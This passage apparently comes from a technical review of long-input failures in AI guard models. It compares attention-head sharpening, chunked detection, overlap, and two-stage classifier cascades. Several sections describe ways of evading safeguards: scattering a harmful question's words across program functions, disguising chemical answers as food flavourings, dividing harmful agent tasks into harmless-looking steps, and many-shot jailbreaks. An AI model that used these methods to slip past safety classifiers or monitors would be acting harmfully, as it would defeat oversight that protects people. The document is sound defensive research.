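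The separate search model's accuracy was only 2.9%, and even with 46 biographies it was just 17.6%. This model represents each biography as a single vector, which can easily lose one item in a long list. A model that attends to individual tokens can still find that item. The best model's accuracy also fell a long way, from 50.1% with 46 biographies.

### Sharpening the selective heads of guard models

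In the guard-model benchmark, Chen and colleagues had already boosted attention to the harmful passage in the selective heads, but their method requires knowing where the passage is. Head sharpening works without knowing the location, by dividing every score in those heads by a temperature below 1, which widens the gaps between scores. At 32,768 words, a gap of 4.4 between the scores of a 100-word passage and those of the other words gives the passage about 20% of a head's attention. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 8.8 and raises the share to 95%.

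This works only if the head ranks the passage above the filler. Suppose that a signal token competes with 32,766 filler tokens that score 8 below it and one that scores close to it. The table shows the signal's weight:

| Temperature | Close competitor scores 1 below the signal | Close competitor scores 1 above the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 87.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
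| 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.005% |

More sharpening is always better when the signal token scores higher than the competing token. If the competitor scores higher, mild sharpening helps a little because it takes weight away from low-scoring filler, but strong sharpening gives almost all the weight to the competitor. Log-length scaling has the same limitation because it also multiplies every score by the same factor.

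Chen and colleagues argue that dilution weakens attention to the passage without changing its rank. Their evidence is that, at every length, the selective heads give the average passage token more attention than the average filler token. But a few of the tens of thousands of filler tokens could still score higher than the passage, and those few would matter most after sharpening.

They tried twelve settings on the six guard models whose attention they had measured. The table shows the average F1 score for unsafe content at four input lengths in words, for the unchanged models and four of the settings:

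| Setting | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.7 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| 1% of heads, temperature 0.5 | 84.0 | 77.1 | 67.9 | 49.6 |
| 5% of heads, temperature 0.5 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 71.9 | 51.5 |
| 10% of heads, temperature 0.5 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| 10% of heads, temperature 0.1 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 |

The best setting for long inputs raised the score at 32,768 words by 16 points, recovering more than a third of what the unchanged models lost between 256 and 32,768 words. Setting the same heads to a temperature of 0.1 gave lower scores than this at every length, and lower scores than the unchanged models on short inputs. This would happen if some heads ranked tokens wrongly, although such strong sharpening could also disrupt the models in other ways.

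### How much of the improvement is better detection

F1 scores are hard to interpret here because a model can raise its score by flagging more inputs. At each length, 2,200 of the 3,800 inputs contain a harmful passage, so a program that flags everything would score 73.3, well above the 56.2 of the sharpened models at 32,768 words. An increase in F1 is therefore weak evidence of better detection unless false alarms stay low.

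Chen and colleagues report false alarms for a more elaborate version of the method, which chooses the best setting for each guard model, input length and type of text (prompt or answer). They used 70% of the harmful and harmless passages to choose the settings and the rest to test them. Averaged over all lengths, the F1 score rose from 64.9 to 76.4 and the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 21.9%. The reported precision barely changed, so the higher F1 score implies that recall rose by about 18 points.

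That is a good trade-off, but a lower threshold might achieve something similar. At 32,768 words, switching Qwen3Guard-Gen from its loose to its strict setting raises recall by 23 points and the false alarm rate by fewer than 4, without any change to attention. A fair test would compare sharpened and unsharpened models at the same false alarm rate.

The improvement also varies widely between models. The table gives F1 scores over all lengths:

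| Guard model | Unchanged | Sharpened | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V2 | 48.4 | 75.0 | 26.6 |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 53.8 | 75.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 13.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 79.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 80.3 | 83.3 | 3.0 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.1 | 1.3 |

The two NemotronGuard models account for 70% of the total gain. Both often gave unreadable verdicts on long inputs, so some of their improvement may come from producing readable verdicts again. Two further tests on long chatbot answers support this explanation. The average false alarm rate fell from 26.3% to 20.4% in one and from 24.9% to 15.8% in the other, even though the method never overturns an "unsafe" verdict and so cannot correct a genuine false alarm. The benchmark also counts unreadable outputs on harmless answers as false alarms, so the decreases probably come from making those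 outputs readable.

Llama Guard 3 gave a readable verdict on every input of 32,768 words, so its gain of 13.5 points is better evidence that sharpening changes how a guard model judges the text. Its recall also rose from 60.3% to 80.7% on NINJA, a set of 960 prompts that hide a harmful request in harmless text written by a language model. The average recall of all six models on NINJA rose from 65.0% to 75.2%. NINJA contains only attacks, so it does not measure false alarms.

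Sharpening requires access to the model's internal attention scores, so developers cannot apply it to guard models available only through an online service. It also adds computation, because the full method runs the guard model normally, then runs it again with sharpening unless the first verdict was "unsafe". In the benchmark, the second run increased the number of tokens processed by a factor of 1.48 at 256 words and 1.76 at 32,768. In ordinary use, where nearly all inputs are harmless, the factor would be closer to 2 because almost every input would need the second run.

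## Splitting the input into pieces

Chunked detection uses only a guard model's verdicts, so it doesn't require access to attention scores as head sharpening does. Software cuts the input into pieces, runs the guard model on each one, and flags the whole input if the model classifies any piece as unsafe. Meta recommends this for Prompt Guard 2 because that model's context window holds only 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues tried it on guard models with much longer windows to see whether shorter inputs would restore detection.

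Their pieces do not overlap. An input of $L$ words becomes $N=\lceil L/W\rceil$ pieces of at most $W$ words each, with $W$ set to 64, 128, 256 or 512. If $f$ is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the verdict on pieces $c_1,\dots,c_N$ is

$$f(x)=\max_{i}\, f(c_i).$$

With 256-word pieces, a document of 32,768 words needs 128 runs of the guard model. The effect on a 40-token request in 32,000 tokens of filler follows from the formulas for attention and averaging, if the request falls within one piece:

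| | Whole input | 256-word piece with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 32,040 | about 333 |
| Signal share | 0.12% | 12% |
| Score gap needed for half the attention | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Average score of the example mean probe | −0.99 | +0.32 |

In a short piece, the request needs a much smaller score gap, and even a plain average stays above zero. Positions stay within the first few hundred tokens, plus the guard model's own instructions, so all of them are familiar from training. The pieces are also about as long as typical safety training texts. Chunked detection should therefore help whichever mechanism causes the misses, so its success can't show which one was responsible.

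### How much detection returns

Chen and colleagues tested all four piece sizes on the six guard models whose attention they had measured. These are average F1 scores for unsafe content:

| Input length in words | Not split | 64-word pieces | 256-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| 1,024 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| 4,096 | 59.8 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| 32,768 | 40.2 | 76.1 | 78.1 |

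With 256-word pieces, the score fell by less than 4 points over the whole range, compared with 42.5 points without splitting.

At 256 words, the score is one point lower with splitting than without it. Dividing the text can't be the cause, because a 256-word input fits in a single 256-word piece and the guard model should receive the same text either way. A possible cause is that the software changes spaces or line breaks when it rebuilds the text.

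F1 also hides the main cost, since flagging every input would already score 73.3. The false alarm rates at 32,768 words show the cost more clearly:

| Piece size in words | Number of pieces | F1 | False alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | 1 | 40.2 | 16% | 29% |
| 512 | 64 | 77.5 | 35% | about 79% |
| 256 | 128 | 78.1 | 45% | about 85% |
| 128 | 256 | 77.4 | 58% | about 90% |
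| 64 | 512 | 76.1 | 75% | about 95% |

The recall figures for split inputs are estimates from the F1 scores and false alarm rates, treating the six models as one average model. Using smaller pieces is much like lowering the threshold. It catches more harmful passages but also flags many more harmless documents. F1 changes little because more than half of the benchmark's inputs are harmful. Pieces of 256 words have the highest F1, but pieces of 512 words would be a better choice for ordinary traffic, which is nearly all harmless.

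Still, splitting does more than shift the threshold. When the longest inputs were split into 512-word pieces, the models caught about 79% of harmful passages, similar to their rate on 256-word inputs without splitting. But their false alarm rate was 35% instead of 15%.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted the piece size to the guard model, input length and type of text, as they did with the sharpening settings. In this version, the guard model first checks the whole input, which is split only if the model does not flag it. On held-out passages of all lengths, average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. These figures imply that recall rose from about 54% to about 84%. Using the best single piece size for each model gave an F1 of 80.4, so adjusting the size to the input length and type of text adds little.

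### Why false alarms rise more slowly than independence predicts

Chunked detection takes a maximum over pieces, so every harmless piece adds a chance of a false alarm. If a guard model wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag

$$1-(1-0.005)^{128}\approx 47\%$$

of harmless documents with 128 pieces. To keep that figure at 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one piece in 12,700. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, gives a similar calculation for its own detector. A false alarm rate of 2.48% per text segment becomes 15.5% per web page, with an average of 6.7 segments on a page.

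The measured false alarm rate for 128 pieces, 45.4%, happens to be close to 47%, but the rate does not grow with the number of pieces as it would if errors were independent. For harmless inputs that fit in one 256-word piece, it was 14.2%. The embedded harmless passages probably caused many of these errors, since some come from tests of excessive caution. With four pieces, the rate was 20.8%. If errors were independent, that increase would imply a false alarm rate of 2.6% for each added piece, and 97% of harmless inputs would be flagged at 128 pieces. The measured 45.4% implies only about 0.4% per added piece.

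Errors that cluster in certain documents would produce this slower growth. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags no pieces in 90% of documents and 5% of pieces in the other 10%. Its average error rate per piece is again 0.5%, but it wrongly flags about 10% of documents with 128 pieces instead of 47%. But nearly all the documents in the difficult group get flagged. If that group consists of security manuals or crime novels, the people who work with them will constantly get false alarms.

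Differences between the six models may also explain some of the slower growth. A model that already flags most long documents can add few more false alarms, so the average rises more slowly.

Chen and colleagues had screened the filler with several guard models, so the false alarm rate on real documents could be higher. False alarms rose despite this screening, perhaps partly because the new pieces began and ended at different points from the screened chunks.

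A developer can limit false alarms by setting the threshold using scores for whole documents instead of single pieces. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a detector that looks for prompt injections in web pages by scoring overlapping 512-token windows and keeping the highest score. The researchers set its threshold using the scores of pages from the training data. Such a threshold accounts for the number of windows in a typical page, but much longer pages will still cause more false alarms.

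### Processing cost and the models that benefit

The version that adjusts the piece size processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single normal run on 256-word inputs and 2.94 times as many on 32,768-word inputs. It often processes the text twice, once whole and once in pieces, and every piece must include its own copy of the guard model's instructions. If the instructions are 300 tokens long, splitting a 43,000-token document into 128 pieces adds about 38,000 tokens.

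Token counts can overstate the extra time, though. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Cutting a text into 128 equal pieces reduces the comparisons within the text by a factor of 128, and the model can process the pieces in parallel.

The benefit varies greatly between guard models. The last column averages the change over five tests, which include the main benchmark, two kinds of attack and two sets of long chatbot answers:

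| Guard model | Benchmark F1, not split | Benchmark F1, split | Average change over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 53.8 | 82.8 | +40.0 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | +40.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | +26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 84.4 | +22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 80.3 | 85.2 | +1.8 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.8 | −0.1 |

Splitting hardly helped the two models that were already most robust. PolyGuard still missed half of the harmful passages at 32,768 words, so it had room to improve. But it wrongly flagged about a third of harmless inputs even at 256 words, and checking many pieces produces more false alarms in a model that flags harmless text so often.

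Almost 18 of YuFeng-XGuard's 22.7 points come from many-shot jailbreaks, where its recall rose from 10.6% to 100%. After splitting, all six models caught all of these attacks. A perfect score is easier to reach here because the guard model has to flag only one of the many harmful examples in each prompt. The test also has no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms. On NINJA, where a single harmful request sits in harmless text, average recall rose from 65.0% to 81.3%.

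### Passages that cross a boundary

Splitting an input can divide a harmful passage. If a 100-word passage starts at a random point, 256-word pieces will divide it about 39% of the time, and 64-word pieces always will. Each part may still be recognisably harmful, but a request about a poison may look harmless if the poison's name is in another piece.

Overlapping the pieces prevents this. If neighbouring pieces share at least as many words as the passage contains, one piece will include the whole passage. The overlap increases the number of pieces by a factor of about $W/(W-O)$, where $W$ is the length of a piece and $O$ is the overlap, both in words. Overlapping 256-word pieces by 128 words doubles the number of pieces, which also doubles the computation and the opportunities for false alarms.

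There is little evidence on how much overlap helps a safety classifier. In document search, *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) found no consistent benefit from overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. An overlap of 256 tokens lowered the average score from 81.9 to 70.8, mostly because of one test that involved finding a passkey in a long text. An overlap of 512 tokens gave an average of 80.8 and a better passkey result than no overlap, but increased the running time from 43 to 80 minutes. These results come from matching a question to a document, so they may not apply to a guard model that flags a document because of one piece.

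Covering more text doesn't always help. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that reads two windows of a document separately and then reconciles the results. Extending its coverage lowered recall by 2.06 points. The paper suggests that broader coverage helps only with a suitable way to combine the pieces.

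### Harm that no single piece contains

Some inputs are harmful only as a whole. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, defines such cases formally. An instruction $I$ and every page $o_i$ that the agent reads are harmless individually, but

$$\text{harm}(I,o_1,\dots,o_n)=\text{true}.$$

Evidence of a danger can be spread across several pieces even when no attacker has split it up. One page might mention a guest's peanut allergy, another might list peanuts among the ingredients of a dish, and a third might say that the dish is for that guest. A classifier that checks each page separately could classify every page correctly and still miss the danger.

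Attackers can create the same situation on purpose by dividing a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 582 conversations in which an AI agent carries out such a task, usually in about seven steps. The monitors used the language model Gemma 4, with thresholds that allowed at most 10% false alarms:

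| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's current action | 78.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% |
| The whole conversation so far | The purpose of all the tasks together | 95.6% |
| Quotations from the conversation | The quotations | 93.2% |

The first two monitors classify the same thing, so the difference of about 16 points is a fair estimate of what the earlier conversation adds. The monitor that received single messages still detected most attacks, perhaps because the agent's later messages often make the harm explicit. Models from the same family generated and monitored the conversations, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, so recall in real use would probably be lower.

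In the monitor in the last row, one run of the model reads the conversation and extracts quotations, and a second run scores them. This monitor's recall was almost as high as that of the monitors that judged the full text. Extraction can therefore gather evidence from distant parts of a conversation into one short input, which is impossible when each part is judged separately. But the extracting model still has to read the whole conversation and could overlook a rare signal in a very long one.

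*AgentHazard* (2026) tested guard models on a similar problem, and they did less well. Given only the first step of a harmful task, no guard model flagged more than 5% of cases. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.1% with one step, 11.6% with two, 22.0% with three, and still only 27.0% with all the steps. Joining the pieces helps, but the guard model must also recognise that they are harmful together. The test did not present later steps separately, so some of the increase may come from steps that are suspicious on their own.

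Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic encountered attacks of this kind when they paid people to get past Claude's safeguards. One method was to scatter the words of a harmful question across functions in a computer program and ask Claude to put them together. Another was to get Claude to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless when read without the request.

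In response, they replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads the answer together with the request. A question scattered in fragments often becomes visible in the answer, because Claude has to put the fragments together to respond. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. There were so few cases that the drop could be due to chance, and the two systems also protected different versions of Claude, which could have affected the rates.

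### Checking suspicious cases again

Splitting also removes context that would show a passage to be harmless. A villain's threat, a quotation in a court judgment or a list of chemicals that should never be mixed can look dangerous without the surrounding pages. A second classifier that reads flagged passages in context could correct such errors and would not need to process most of the traffic.

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage arrangement for requests to Gemini. A cheap probe gives the whole prompt a score $s$, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

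$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{safe} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2,\\ \text{unsafe} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

The language model therefore classifies only the prompts where the probe is uncertain. To choose the thresholds, the researchers start from a system that sends everything to the language model. They then let the probe classify the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, starting where this adds the fewest errors per language model call avoided. Errors can fall at first, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong.

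The rolling attention probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% across all the tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%. Combining them gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The researchers also plotted results for many thresholds on the test data, which may make the best combination look slightly better than it is.

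The paper gives the share of prompts passed to the language model as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, while a fiftieth of the cost would correspond to 2% if all prompts cost the same. The saving is large in any case. But the published error for the combination covers short and long prompts together, so it doesn't show how well the combination works on million-token inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, with computing costs relative to separate classifiers for requests and answers:

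| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier passes about 10% of traffic to one three times its size. This system uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a more efficient large classifier accounts for a threefold reduction. The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier because its probe reuses activations that Claude has already computed. When the probe passes a case on, the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Each system's vulnerability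 rate is based on between 1 and 13 discoveries, so the rates don't reliably rank the last three systems.

Neither group used chunked detection as the first stage, but a rough calculation shows what it might achieve. With the length-based settings, splitting caught about 84% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 29.4% of harmless ones. Suppose a second classifier reread each flagged piece with its surrounding text, cleared 90% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real cases. The false alarm rate would then fall to 2.9% and recall to 80%. The second classifier would have to check nearly a third of harmless traffic, far more than the 5.5% of all traffic that Claude's probe passes on. It would also never receive a request scattered so widely that every piece looked safe, unless another classifier had read the whole input.
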